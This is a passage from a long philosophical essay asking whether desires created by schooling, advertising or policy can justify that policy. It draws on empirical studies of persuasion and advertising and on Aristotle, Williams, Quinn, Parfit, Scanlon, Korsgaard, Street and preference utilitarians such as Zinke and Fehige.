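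Another measure of the effect is the *persuasion rate*, the share of students who came to hold the government's view because of the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8 per cent, so on a typical question about 92 out of every 100 of these students still did not share the government's view. But the rate was above 20 per cent for more than a quarter of the questions. Cantoni and colleagues compared these figures with estimates of 3 to 8 per cent for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

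Several findings count against the possibility that the students had only learned what they were supposed to say. The survey was private, and most of its questions looked nothing like exam questions. Answers varied widely, and 65 per cent of the students rated local government's trustworthiness at three or less out of five. Those who had used the new books were no more trusting of banks, foreign investors or people in general, so they hadn't simply become more agreeable. A weakness is that only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates completed the survey. The team later collected 347 paper questionnaires from students who had not taken part, and the effects were in the same direction for eight of the twelve groups of questions.

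Most of the questions were about beliefs. A student who comes to think that officials are honest may still want the same thing as before, honest officials. The question about markets asked which kind of economy students preferred, but someone may prefer more planning because she now believes that markets cause chaos. The environmental questions came closer to asking about wants, since they asked whether students would pay more tax to protect nature and whether they would put environmental protection ahead of growth. The government failed to change these attitudes as it intended, perhaps because students thought environmental protection would hold back the economy, or because the books said little about it. Attitudes moved slightly away from the government's aim, though not by a statistically significant amount.

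Students' behaviour changed less clearly than their opinions. Those taught from the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their doubts about markets. They were not significantly more likely to vote or join political organisations, but they had few opportunities to do either.

Hayek relied on competition to limit each producer's influence. The Chinese state had no competitor in the classroom, since every province except Shanghai used the same politics textbooks, and pupils had to study them to get into university. Even so, the state fell well short of determining what students thought, at least in a group with internet access and a reputation for liberal views. Pupils elsewhere may have been easier to persuade, though they may also have learned less of the material.

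### Television advertising for 288 brands

Advertisers have much less of their audience's time. Comparing sales with advertising budgets isn't enough to show what they achieve with it, because companies tend to advertise when and where they expect to sell more. An ice-cream maker who advertises in July will sell well in July even if nobody watches the ads.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, got round this by using the way American companies buy airtime. Companies buy most of it long in advance, often in bulk, and the rest depends on which slots happen to be available or cheap. A local market may therefore get more advertisements for a brand in one week than in another for reasons unrelated to demand there. The economists compared sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the same shops as advertising varied, allowing for the season,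 national trends, prices and competitors' advertising. As a check, they also compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets.

They reported the results as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.1 means that raising advertising by 1 per cent raises total sales, now and later, by 0.1 per cent. The median across the brands was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. The median brand would sell only about 1 per cent more if it doubled its advertising. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

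These effects are much smaller than earlier estimates. Reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, possibly because researchers are more likely to publish large effects. In the 1980s, experimenters used cable television to show different advertisements to randomly chosen households, and the average elasticity for established products was 0.05.

Galbraith thought that advertising budgets were too big for economists to ignore. Shapiro and colleagues estimated that for more than 80 per cent of the brands, the last dollars spent in a given week did not pay for themselves, and that the whole advertising schedule was profitable for only about a third. Their discussions with managers suggested that firms may overspend because managers overestimate the effect of advertising, or fear for their careers if someone shows that their campaigns lose money. So a large budget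 is not good evidence even that an advertisement sells the product.

This counts against the idea that a soap company can make people want whatever it likes, but it has less bearing on Galbraith's claim that production as a whole creates wants. If advertisements for two colas merely move customers between them, each company may sell more when it advertises, even though nobody wants cola more than before. Conversely, decades of advertising by all the cola companies may have made it normal to drink cola with lunch, and a study of how one brand's sales respond to its own advertising wouldn't detect this. The researchers also counted an advertisement's effects for only a year after it ran, so they would have missed a taste that someone picked up from television as a child and kept for life.

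### Brands that people bring with them when they move

In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2010; final version 2012), Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow looked for slower influences by studying American consumers who had moved house. Suppose two women live in the same street and use the same supermarket, but one of them grew up in a distant state where a different brand of coffee dominated. They see the same products, prices and advertisements. If only these things affected what people buy, where the women used to live should make no difference.

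It did make a difference, and experiences from fifty years earlier still influenced what people bought. The economists estimated that differences in brand preferences account for 40 per cent of the variation in brands' market shares from one place to another.

These preferences need not come from advertising. In a presentation of the work, Bronnenberg and colleagues listed habit, learning, advertising and the influence of other people as possible sources. The woman from the distant state may buy her old brand because she saw its advertisements as a girl, or because her mother bought it. In either case she kept her ranking of brands after she moved, which is closer to a changed preference than anything in the television study. But this is a preference between brands of coffee, and where she grew up may have had nothing to do with her wanting coffee.

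The findings do lend some support to the symmetry argument. The economists' simulations suggest that brand preferences create large barriers for new competitors and can explain why the first brand in a market often stays ahead. If a rival had arrived first, many of the same customers would presumably have become loyal to it instead. So a coffee company with loyal customers in Chicago can't assume that its coffee is better than a competitor's, since the competitor may have equally loyal customers in Seattle just because it got there first.

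### What can justify a school?

Hayek's poetry teacher is a harder case for the circularity argument than any advertiser, because most people think she is doing something worthwhile. Rothbard used education to accuse Galbraith of inconsistency. Galbraith wanted the government to spend more on what he called investment in men, partly for its effect on people's literary and artistic demands. Rothbard replied that Galbraith had accused business of creating artificial wants and was now proposing that the state create them by compulsion.

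The accusation would be fair if Galbraith had defended schools by citing their pupils' later demand for books. A school that makes its pupils love Latin, and then cites that love as the need it was meeting, is in the same position as the shoe company. Citing the pupils' gratitude twenty years later raises similar problems.

Much of what schools teach can be justified without appealing to desires that schooling produced. Someone who can read a medicine label and check a bill is less likely to poison herself or get cheated, and she would want to avoid both whether or not she had gone to school. Her neighbours also benefit if she can read a warning sign. But these benefits don't explain why a school should teach her to enjoy poetry, or to care about telling the truth when a lie would be convenient.

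The defence of teaching poetry, like that of opera, has to be that poetry is worth liking. The teacher might say that a good poem can make us notice things we would otherwise miss. It still matters whether her pupils like poetry, because a bored pupil will probably notice very little. So the taste she creates may be necessary for the benefit without justifying the lessons. Similarly, a patient may have to learn to tolerate a drug before it can cure her, but her tolerance is not the reason for prescribing it.

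A school can't avoid the problem by leaving its pupils' tastes alone. If it never mentions poetry, few of them will come to like poetry, and they will learn what to enjoy from their friends, their parents and whoever is selling things to them.

### Aristotle on learning to enjoy the right things

Aristotle thought that shaping desires was a central task of education and politics. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, he argued that people are born with the capacity for virtues of character, such as courage and generosity, but acquire the virtues themselves through practice. We become builders by building, and in the same way we become just by doing just things. A child may at first share her toys because her father insists. If all goes well, she eventually shares them gladly because she sees that it is fair.

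On this view, a person's pleasures are a sign of her character. Someone who turns down a third helping is moderate if she is content with that, but not yet moderate if she resents it. Good upbringing therefore has to change what people enjoy as well as what they do. Aristotle doubted that argument alone could do this. He compared the student's soul to soil that a farmer has to prepare before the seed will grow, and he thought that people who live by their feelings will not listen to reasons for living differently.

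People can enjoy what their teachers trained them to enjoy without having been well brought up. A boy who grows up among thieves may become a skilful and cheerful thief, and his cheerfulness shows only that the training worked. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players, which is why people need teachers, and that practice forms good and bad habits of character in the same way. He needed something other than enjoyment to tell good habits from bad ones, and he looked for it in an account of what it is for a human being to live well. Just as a good flautist plays the flute well, he argued, a good human life consists in doing well what is characteristic of human beings, above all using reason.

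Many philosophers doubt that this account is detailed enough to settle what children should learn to enjoy. The method may also be circular. Aristotle said that students of ethics need good habits first, because they have to start from convictions about what is fine and just. If only well-brought-up people can appreciate the reasons for their upbringing, a critic may suspect that the upbringing produced the appreciation. The thief could defend his own upbringing the same way, by saying that only people raised among thieves can appreciate a skillful burglary.

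Aristotle has a partial answer. He thought that upbringing has to teach us *that* something is so before we can learn *why* it is so. A child who already feels that cheating is wrong can later ask why, and learn that it takes advantage of people who kept to the rules. This reason doesn't mention her feelings, and the people she would have cheated can accept it too. The thief has more trouble finding a reason that his victims could accept. A thorough enough upbringing could still make bad reasons look good, so being able to give reasons is a safeguard but not a proof.

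### Standards for someone who could choose our desires

Richard Arneson, an American political philosopher, has considered what standards a planner could use in forming people's desires. An official who could decide what the next generation will want couldn't base her decision on their wants, because those wants would depend on what she decided.

A teacher who could choose her pupils' desires might try to have those desires satisfied as far as possible. If she cares about the proportion satisfied, she should give the pupils a few easy desires, such as a wish to count paving stones. If she cares about the total number, she should give them thousands of trivial desires that they can satisfy. Either way, she would avoid teaching anyone to want to write a great symphony, since nearly everyone who wants to will fail. Most parents would be appalled by either curriculum, even if they believed that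 every child would end up satisfied. Their reaction is hard to explain if satisfying desires is all that matters.

The planner could instead ask which desires are useful whatever else a person wants. Curiosity and a willingness to practise are candidates. This standard fits the common view that a school should prepare its pupils for many kinds of life, and it explains much of the ordinary timetable. But curiosity and practice also help a burglar, so she would need something more to explain why she shouldn't train burglars.

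Or she could ask which things are worth wanting. In *Human Flourishing versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999), Arneson defended an *objective-list* account of well-being, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Such lists typically include friendship, knowledge and achievement. A planner who accepted one could teach children to want what is on it, partly because they are more likely to get good things if they want them. Her reasoning would not be circular, since on her view friendship would be good for them even if she had taught them to prefer something else.

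The disagreement is then about what belongs on the list. A convent school and a secular academy may agree on friendship and arithmetic, but only the convent school would include prayer. Both may produce graduates who are happy with what they learned to want. The two schools would have to settle whether there is a God and what prayer does for people, which is much harder than surveying their former pupils.

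## If all reasons rest on desires, can there be a gap at all?

The convent school and the secular academy disagree about prayer, but both assume that some things are worth wanting whether or not anybody wants them. Many philosophers reject this assumption and think that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve something she wants. If they are right, it may be hard to distinguish what moves people from what justifies their acts. A school that taught a girl to want to pray would also give her a reason to pray, and a company that made people want new shoes would give them a reason to buy some.

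### The Humean theory of reasons

Philosophers call this view the Humean theory of reasons, after David Hume, though they dispute whether Hume held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that there is a reason for someone to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires, and that this desire is the source of the reason. The theory is about normative reasons, not motives.

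Mark Schroeder, a leading defender of the theory, describes it in *The Humean Theory of Reasons* as the claim that every reason a person has must be explained by some psychological state of that person, such as a desire. In his example, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. If there will be dancing at a party, Ronnie has a reason to go that Bradley lacks, apparently just because they want different things. On Schroeder's version of the theory, Ronnie's reason is the fact that there will be dancing, and his desire explains why this fact is a reason for him. So Ronnie can decide to go by thinking about the dancing, without thinking about himself. But an example about taste can't show that all reasons work this way.

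The Humean theory causes trouble for morality. Suppose a dictator orders a massacre, and calling it off would serve none of his desires. On this theory, he has no reason to call it off. If an act is wrong only when the person doing it has a reason not to, the massacre wasn't wrong. A Humean can avoid this conclusion by saying that an act may be wrong even if the person doing it has no reason to refrain, but many philosophers would sooner give up the theory. Induced desires raise a related worry, because if a person's desires determine her reasons, anyone who can control her desires can control her reasons too.

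### Williams on gin and petrol

Bernard Williams defended a broadly Humean view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He distinguished two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the *internal* reading, the claim is true only if the act would serve some motive the person has. On the *external* reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams doubted that any external claims were true.

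Williams began with a crude model on which every desire gives a reason, and then corrected it. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, and he acts rationally given what he believes. But Williams thought it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. He added that a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act will help satisfy it. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire for gin involves no mistake, but this bottle won't satisfy it.

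So even on Williams's view, people can act on a desire that gives them no reason to act. He also thought that many kinds of motive can give someone a reason, including loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects, and that they needn't be selfish. A person's motives can change as she deliberates. If she imagines more vividly what it would be like to get what she wants, perhaps because a friend urges her to, she may stop wanting it. Williams thought there was no sharp boundary between reasoning and inspiration or conversion.

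Williams's example of an external claim comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his present motives would never lead him to enlist. Williams argued that if the family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason, and for that he would need a new motive. His family might give him one with a moving speech. But to show that he had a reason all along, they would have to claim that correct deliberation would have led him to the new motive whatever he wanted at first. Williams couldn't see what such deliberation could start from. He suspected that people who seem to make external claims are often making hopeful internal ones, and sometimes mean little more than that things would be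 better if the person acted that way.

Critics often read Williams as arguing that reasons must be able to motivate, that only desires can motivate, and that reasons therefore require desires. That argument won't persuade anyone who thinks a belief can motivate by itself. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, a later article, defends a different reading and argues that philosophers have widely misunderstood Williams.

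But suppose the family's speech works and contains no falsehoods. Owen now cares about the family's honour, so on Williams's view he has a reason to enlist. His family have given him a new reason rather than shown him one he had overlooked, so they can't cite it to explain why he should have enlisted before they spoke. The circularity argument gave the same result for the shoe company.

### Can an implanted desire give a reason?

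Williams's rule about false beliefs disqualifies many induced desires. If a woman wants a face cream only because an advertisement told her it removes wrinkles, and it doesn't, her desire gives her no reason to buy it. The rule also covers some mistakes about where a desire came from. Suppose a boy wants to become a priest only because he believes he heard God calling him, when he actually heard his uncle speaking from behind a curtain. His desire depends on a false belief, so it gives him no reason to enter a seminary.

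Other induced desires don't depend on any false belief. A radio manufacturer might put a harmless additive in a town's water supply that makes people love having the radio on. A woman who drinks the water has no false beliefs about radios, and she would still love having the radio on if she learned about the additive. On Williams's view, she seems to have as good a reason to turn on her radio as someone who has loved radio since childhood. She may also hate that a company tampered with her, which would give her a reason to seek a cure. That reason would compete with her reason to turn on the radio but wouldn't remove it.

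Many people will find this hard to accept, but a Humean can reply, much as Hayek replied to Galbraith, that if outside causes disqualified a desire, hardly any desire would give a reason. For example, people like sugar because their ancestors needed calories, and they like the songs that were popular when they were fifteen.

### Quinn's radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn thought Humeans made a more basic mistake. In a 1993 paper, quoted at length in Smithies and Weiss's *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, he imagined being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn granted that this state may explain why he turns on a particular radio, but "it does not make the act sensible". He thought the state gave him not even a weak reason to turn it on. To have a reason, he would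 have to think that turning on the radio leads to something good or avoids something bad.

The behaviour of the man in Quinn's case is not a reflex, because it depends on his beliefs, like that of someone who wants a beer and goes to the fridge. As Smithies and Weiss point out, he would stay out of a room if he believed that someone had wired the radios to explosives. Some philosophers define a desire as a disposition to do whatever would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. By that definition he desires to turn on radios, and a Humean who thinks that every desire gives a reason must say that he has a reason to turn them on.

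The Humean could say that only some desires give reasons, since her theory requires only that every reason come from a desire. But then she has to explain why the desire to have radios on gives none, and she can't say that having them on is worthless, because on her view nothing has worth apart from people's desires.

A better reply is that the man's state isn't a full desire. Quinn himself wasn't sure whether it was. If the man would take pleasure in the thought of the radios being on, it no longer seems absurd that he has a small reason to turn them on, but if he would take none, his state looks more like a compulsion than a desire. The philosopher Michael Smith suggested that it falls short of a desire because the man wouldn't *like* the radios to be on. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks any tendency to feel attracted to turning them on, which is slightly different, since someone can feel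 attracted to retirement and then be bored by it. They argue that a person has a reason only if she could reasonably conclude, on reflection, that she has one. When the man reflects, he finds nothing that favors turning on radios. They conclude that he has no reason to do it, and therefore no desire to, because giving reasons is part of what makes a basic state of mind a desire.

This reply can rescue the Humean theory from Quinn's case, but it implies that a state's power to move someone isn't what enables it to justify anything, since the man's state reliably moves him without giving him a reason. If a desire does give a reason, it must do so because of some other feature, such as how the person feels about what she wants.

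The reply also doesn't exclude induced desires in general. Advertisers usually try to make people feel attracted to things, rather than to produce Quinn's bare disposition, and the additive in the water produces attraction too. Smithies and Weiss are not Humeans, because they allow that some reasons don't come from desires, but they give desires a larger role than many of the theory's critics do. They hold that a basic desire, one that isn't based on any further reason, gives some reason to act by itself. They accept this even for a man who feels a yen to drink a can of paint, though his reason not to make himself sick is much stronger. So the woman who loves having the radio on presumably has some reason to turn it on.

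Smithies and Weiss compare basic desires with perceptions, which give us reasons for belief without needing further support. This suggests a way to discount the woman's desire. Once she learns about the additive, she might stop trusting her attraction to radios, just as people stop trusting their eyes about the colour of a wall under a red lamp. But eyesight can mislead us about the wall only because the wall has a colour apart from how it looks. Smithies and Weiss can make the comparison because they treat a feeling of attraction as a reason to believe that its object has some value. A strict Humean can't easily do so, because if radios are worth having on only because people want them on, the woman's attraction can't be mistaken.

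### Parfit and Scanlon on the source of reasons

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon think the Humean has the order of explanation backwards. They think a person's reasons come from features of what she wants, not from the fact that she wants it. If a novel is funny, that is a reason to read it. People who see this may come to want to read it, but their wanting to adds nothing to its merits. Scanlon thought no more basic notion could explain what a reason is, and he explained desire partly in terms of reasons. Part of desiring something, in the ordinary sense, is that some feature of it seems to count in its favour. This is why he found it bizarre that Quinn's man feels an urge to turn on radios but sees nothing good about their being on.

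The view can explain the party too. Ronnie will enjoy the dancing and Bradley won't, so Ronnie's reason may come from the enjoyment. If Ronnie wanted to dance but would hate every minute of it, and nobody else would benefit, it would be much less clear that he still had a reason to go. Dancy makes the same point when he says that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather undergo agony next Tuesday than a mild pain next Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will hate the agony as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Suppose a drug company produced the same indifference in people, who then willingly signed up for its painful trials, held on Tuesdays. If none of their other desires counted against taking part, a simple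 Humean would have to say that on Monday they had no reason to refuse. On Parfit's view, the coming agony gave them a reason to refuse, whatever the company had done to their preferences.

This is a strong case for Parfit and Scanlon, because hardly anyone doubts that agony is bad. Their view is harder to apply where people disagree about which features count. The convent school's graduates may be sure that prayer is valuable, and so say that they are responding to its value. But their education could have made them feel just as sure even if prayer had no value.

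### Would the motive survive the truth about its origin?

Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, criticised views like Parfit's and Scanlon's for a related reason. Suppose morality requires someone to die rather than do a certain thing, and she asks whether this demand is justified. A philosopher who believes in independent facts about what people ought to do can only answer that it is. Korsgaard argued that nobody discovers such facts, and that philosophers believe in them because they are already confident in their own convictions. This argument doesn't prove there are no such facts, but appealing to them won't help a graduate who has begun to suspect that her school manufactured her confidence.

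Korsgaard approached the problem through Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist who wrote that politicians had invented virtue to keep people in line. She thought that even if this story explained morality well, people who believed it would no longer feel committed to being moral. Nobody will give up what she most wants just because a politician finds her obedience convenient. So an account of morality must explain why people have moral motives, and those motives must still seem justified to someone who knows the explanation.

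This demand rules out some learned motives but not all of them. Suppose a carpenter teaches his apprentice to measure everything twice. If she asks why, he can tell her that wood is expensive, and she will probably go on measuring twice. Now suppose an employer teaches his servant to be humble so that he won't ask for higher wages. If the servant finds this out, he may decide to stop being humble. Both learned their motives from someone else, but only the apprentice is likely to keep hers once she knows why she was taught it.

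Korsgaard, following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, also denied that a motive's strength can give it authority. If a person's strongest desire always gave her the strongest reason, she would always do what she had most reason to do and so could never go wrong. This is another reason a publicity campaign doesn't justify itself by making people want something very badly.

According to Korsgaard, Hume's moral philosophy meets the demand in its own way. He compared some philosophers to anatomists, because they explain moral feelings, and others to painters, because they make virtue attractive. On her reading, morality is justified because the painters can use the anatomists' findings, though neither job seems to include justifying it. Morality's claims on people are justified if they accept it when they learn the truth about where it comes from, but not if philosophers have to hide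 that truth to keep them moral. A council could test its own publicity in a similar way, by asking whether a poster would still persuade anyone if it also explained why the council had put it up.

But passing the test may not be enough. Hume admitted that he had little to say to a clever knave who sees no harm in a profitable injustice that nobody will notice. An honest man will treasure his integrity, but only because he is already honest. Korsgaard said this looks at first like the old joke about a child who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hates it. The servant's humility could likewise pass the test only because it influences how he judges it. If his training was thorough enough, he might learn exactly why his employer taught him humility and still feel grateful, because he is too humble to think he deserved higher wages.

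Korsgaard thought this approach, if followed through, leads to Kant's view that moral claims get their authority from the person's own will. People can step back from their motives and decide whether to act on them, which gives them a kind of authority over themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account of rationality she defended, a rational person acts consistently on general principles that make up their idea of who they are. To be rational in this sense, the servant must do more than go on feeling humble, though his employer may also have shaped his idea of who he is.

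### Street on values that depend only on valuing

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, doubts that reflection can lead a person to something that doesn't depend on her values. On Street's view, set out in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and other papers, nothing is valuable apart from the attitudes of creatures who value things. A claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows from her own values and the ordinary facts. A person can still be mistaken about her reasons, because she may have misunderstood the facts or what her values imply. Valuing is also more than having an urge. Someone who says she values her health and knows she must exercise to keep it, but sees no reason at all to exercise, doesn't value her health. So Street need not say that Quinn's man values having radios on.

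Street defended Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. She argued that if his attitude were fully consistent with everything else he valued, he would have the strange reasons he thought he had. She thought he seems irrational partly because people don't imagine in enough detail what he would have to be like.

Street also discussed how natural selection has shaped what human beings care about. It favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. If there were independent facts about what is valuable, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. Street concluded that there are no such facts. On her view, a value can give someone reasons even if its cause had nothing to do with whether it was true.

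So the additive doesn't automatically disqualify the woman's love of radio. If she values having a mind of her own, she may have grounds for resisting a taste that a company gave her without asking, though she may have none if she doesn't mind where her tastes come from. A company might also replace all her values at once, leaving her no basis for objecting. Parfit could still say that she now valued the wrong things. Street couldn't say this from a standpoint outside all values, but could say that other people, judging by their own values, have excellent reasons to stop the company.

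### Reasons for the persuaded and reasons for the persuader

Parfit and Scanlon can easily separate wanting something from having a reason to pursue it, but a policy can change people's reasons as well as their wants. Before the woman drank the water, the radio bored her. Now it gives her pleasure, and Parfit and Scanlon can count that pleasure as a reason to turn it on. The manufacturer might therefore defend the additive by saying that it created a new pleasure. But he has to show that the pleasure was worth what it took to produce it, including drugging a whole town without asking. He can't show this by pointing out that people now want the radio on.

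For a Humean, a person's reasons depend on their own desires. Ronnie's love of dancing explains why Ronnie should go to the party, but it gives Bradley no reason to go. Likewise, the woman's love of radio gives her a reason to turn hers on, but it gives her neighbour no reason to put up with the noise unless he cares whether she gets what she wants. Nor does it show that the manufacturer had a reason to drug her. Any reason he had came from his own desires, presumably for money. She can therefore consistently think that she has a reason to listen to the radio and a reason to sue the manufacturer.

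On the Humean theory, the manufacturer may have had no reason to leave the water alone if he cared only about money and was sure that nobody would catch him, just as the dictator had no reason to call off the massacre. Critics of the theory will regard this as a serious defect. But lacking a reason doesn't help the manufacturer defend himself to the town, because his desire for money gives the residents no reason to accept what he did.

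The case is more complicated if the persuader is a philanthropist who wants there to be as many satisfied desires in the world as possible. She puts the additive in the water and gives everyone a free radio. On the Humean theory, she had a reason to do this, and the desires she was going to create are part of it. But they matter to her only because of what she already wanted. A philanthropist who wanted to help people get what they already want would have had no such reason.

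Williams treated moral education in a similar way. He asked whether it is rational for a society to raise people to care about fairness. He answered that it is, so far as the question makes sense, and added that we have reason to encourage such motives in others because, for example, we have them ourselves. So a father who teaches his daughter to play fair can give his own love of fairness as his reason, but not hers, because she didn't have it until he taught her.

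## Which preferences should count when a policy changes them?

The father who teaches his daughter to play fair can act on his own love of fairness. A preference utilitarian would ask him to also consider what his daughter wants, which depends partly on what he teaches her. Preference utilitarians believe that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they prefer, with strong preferences counting for more than weak ones. They also believe that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Many people accept the first claim, about welfare, without being utilitarians.

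Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) surveys the arguments for the claim about welfare. The philosopher Peter Railton thought that something can be good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of it. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that will never appeal to her. The economist John Harsanyi held that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". This principle is appealing partly because it gives officials no excuse for overruling people for their own good, but it offers less protection against an official who can change what people want.

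The people affected by a choice usually have the same preferences whichever option is chosen, so there is one set of preferences to satisfy. If three members of a family want curry and the fourth wants pizza about as much, curry satisfies the family's preferences better. But suppose the family is deciding where to live. In the mountains the children would come to love skiing, and by the sea they would come to love sailing, so the family's preferences would depend on the choice. The parents can't choose the option that best satisfies the family's preferences until they know which set to use, or how to compare the two sets.

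### Changing the world or changing the preference

The philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana and would prefer an apple, we can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, we can feed him or persuade him to want to die. Nearly everyone thinks we should feed Ben. But if only the total amount of satisfaction matters, neither way is better in itself.

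Zinke thinks a utilitarian would go too far in saying that we should always leave preferences alone and change the world to fit them. In one of her cases, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents can't make the dream come true, so if they want her to have satisfied preferences, they should try to interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk. Years later, Ann is planning her honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains, her husband wants to go to the sea, and they can afford only one trip. A friend who wants them both to be satisfied will try to change one of their minds.

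These cases are persuasive, perhaps partly because the methods are so mild. If Ann's parents secretly gave her a pill that made her indifferent to singing, fewer readers would approve, even if the pill worked as well as the painting lessons.

One might object that Ann also doesn't want anyone to tamper with her ambitions, so changing them would frustrate a further preference. Zinke replies that we should then change that further preference first. If Ann has a series of such preferences, each protecting the one below, we should start at the top or change them all at once. This is the correct answer if only the total matters, but it treats a wish to be left alone as just another preference to adjust, and so removes one of the few protections the theory seemed to offer.

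Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and gives her intense preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she will passionately want it to be even. No improvement in anyone's circumstances could produce as much satisfaction as connecting everyone to the machine, so it seems that a preference utilitarian must try to connect everyone.

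A utilitarian could reply that nobody should build such a machine, because it might break down or fall into the wrong hands. Those risks would be a good reason not to build one, but they don't explain what would be wrong with the result if the machine worked perfectly.

To avoid this conclusion, Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences if we can, and change them only if we can't. The rule gives the right answers about Ben, the pop star and the machine, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. The natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences. Someone who accepts this values autonomy in addition to satisfaction, and so is no longer a pure preference utilitarian.

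The rule is also less protective than it looks. Preferences about what to build on a single site nearly always conflict, so the council can't satisfy them all. Zinke's rule would then let the council change them, as the friend did with the honeymoon couple, but it doesn't specify whether to change the preferences of the people who want a park or those of the people who want a racetrack.

### Four rules for the park and the racetrack

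Before any campaign, 700 of the town's 1,000 residents preferred the park and 300 preferred the track. Either campaign would win a large majority for its own project. The table applies four rules to the choice between two policies: campaigning for the track and building it, or campaigning for the park and building it.

| Rule | Track and its campaign | Park and its campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
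| Follow original preferences | 300 in favour | 700 in favour | Park |
| Satisfy the most people afterwards | 950 satisfied | 850 satisfied | Track |
| Require a majority before and after | 300 before, 950 after | 700 before, 850 after | Park |
| Frustrate the fewest people afterwards | 50 frustrated | 150 frustrated | Track |

Following original preferences prevents a council from ignoring what people want and then changing their preferences to match its policy. But it assumes that a preference has more authority if it came before the policy, which is doubtful even within one person's life. In an example of Heathwood's, someone wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but becomes strongly averse to the idea as the day approaches. It seems better for him not to jump, however long he wanted to. If he had changed his mind only because his wife talked him out of it, a strict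 rule of following original preferences would still favor jumping.

Choosing the policy that satisfies the most people afterwards avoids this mistake, but it assumes that creating a satisfied preference is as good as satisfying an existing one. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the corresponding view of welfare *proactive*. On this view, a person benefits from acquiring a new desire that is satisfied, whereas on a *reactive* view she can benefit only from the satisfaction of her existing desires. If the proactive assumption is right, Zinke's machine would beat any park or racetrack, because it would leave all 1,000 residents satisfied with an empty site.

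A utilitarian would also consider how much people care. Suppose converts to either project want it only half as much as its original supporters do. The track then scores 300 plus half of 650, or 625, while the park scores 700 plus half of 150, or 775. The track scores higher only if converts care more than 80 per cent as much as the original supporters. So a campaign that wins many lukewarm converts may fail even by the standard most favourable to campaigns.

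A council could avoid choosing between the old preferences and the new ones by requiring a majority under both. The track fails, because only 300 people originally wanted it. The park passes, and it would also pass without a campaign, because 700 people would then prefer it throughout. A council that uses this rule assumes that the town's present and future preferences should each be enough to block a proposal.

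Vetoes can rule out every option. Suppose 600 residents of another town want a swimming pool rather than a library, but after a year's experience of whichever one the council builds, 600 would prefer the library. Neither option has a majority both before and after, so both are vetoed. If the council must build one of them, it needs another rule. If it may also build nothing, exempting that option from the test would give the status quo an advantage that nobody has argued for.

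The last rule comes from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good. He calls this view *antifrustrationism*. It implies that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good by itself, and that what matters is avoiding unsatisfied preferences. Galbraith's economy, which makes people want more goods and then supplies them, would not make them better off by that alone.

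Although this view discourages creating wants, it still favours the track. If every resident ends up wanting one project or the other, the project that satisfies more people also frustrates fewer. The campaign for the track gets no credit for gaining 650 supporters, but it does get credit for removing 650 potential complaints about the missing park.

This result depends on ignoring preferences that people have abandoned. If the council builds the track and the 650 converts' old preference for the park still counts as frustrated, the track frustrates 700 preferences. Building the park frustrates 300, those of the 150 people who still want the track and the 150 who used to want it. Antifrustrationism then favours the park by 400, the same margin as in the original preferences.

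Philosophers disagree about whether abandoned preferences count. The preference utilitarian R. M. Hare counted only what people want at a given time for that same time, which excludes last year's wish for a park this year. This works well for someone who once wanted to go skydiving and no longer does. It works less well for the dead, whose wishes about their remains people often respect although the dead no longer want anything. One suggestion is to ignore a past preference only if the person wanted it satisfied on condition that they still had it. A resident who wanted a park so that she could enjoy walking there has lost nothing if she now prefers a horse track. A resident who wanted it for the town's children may not have attached any such condition. The council would need to know which kind of preference each resident who changed their mind gave up, and a survey in which people only tick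 "park" or "track" won't show this.

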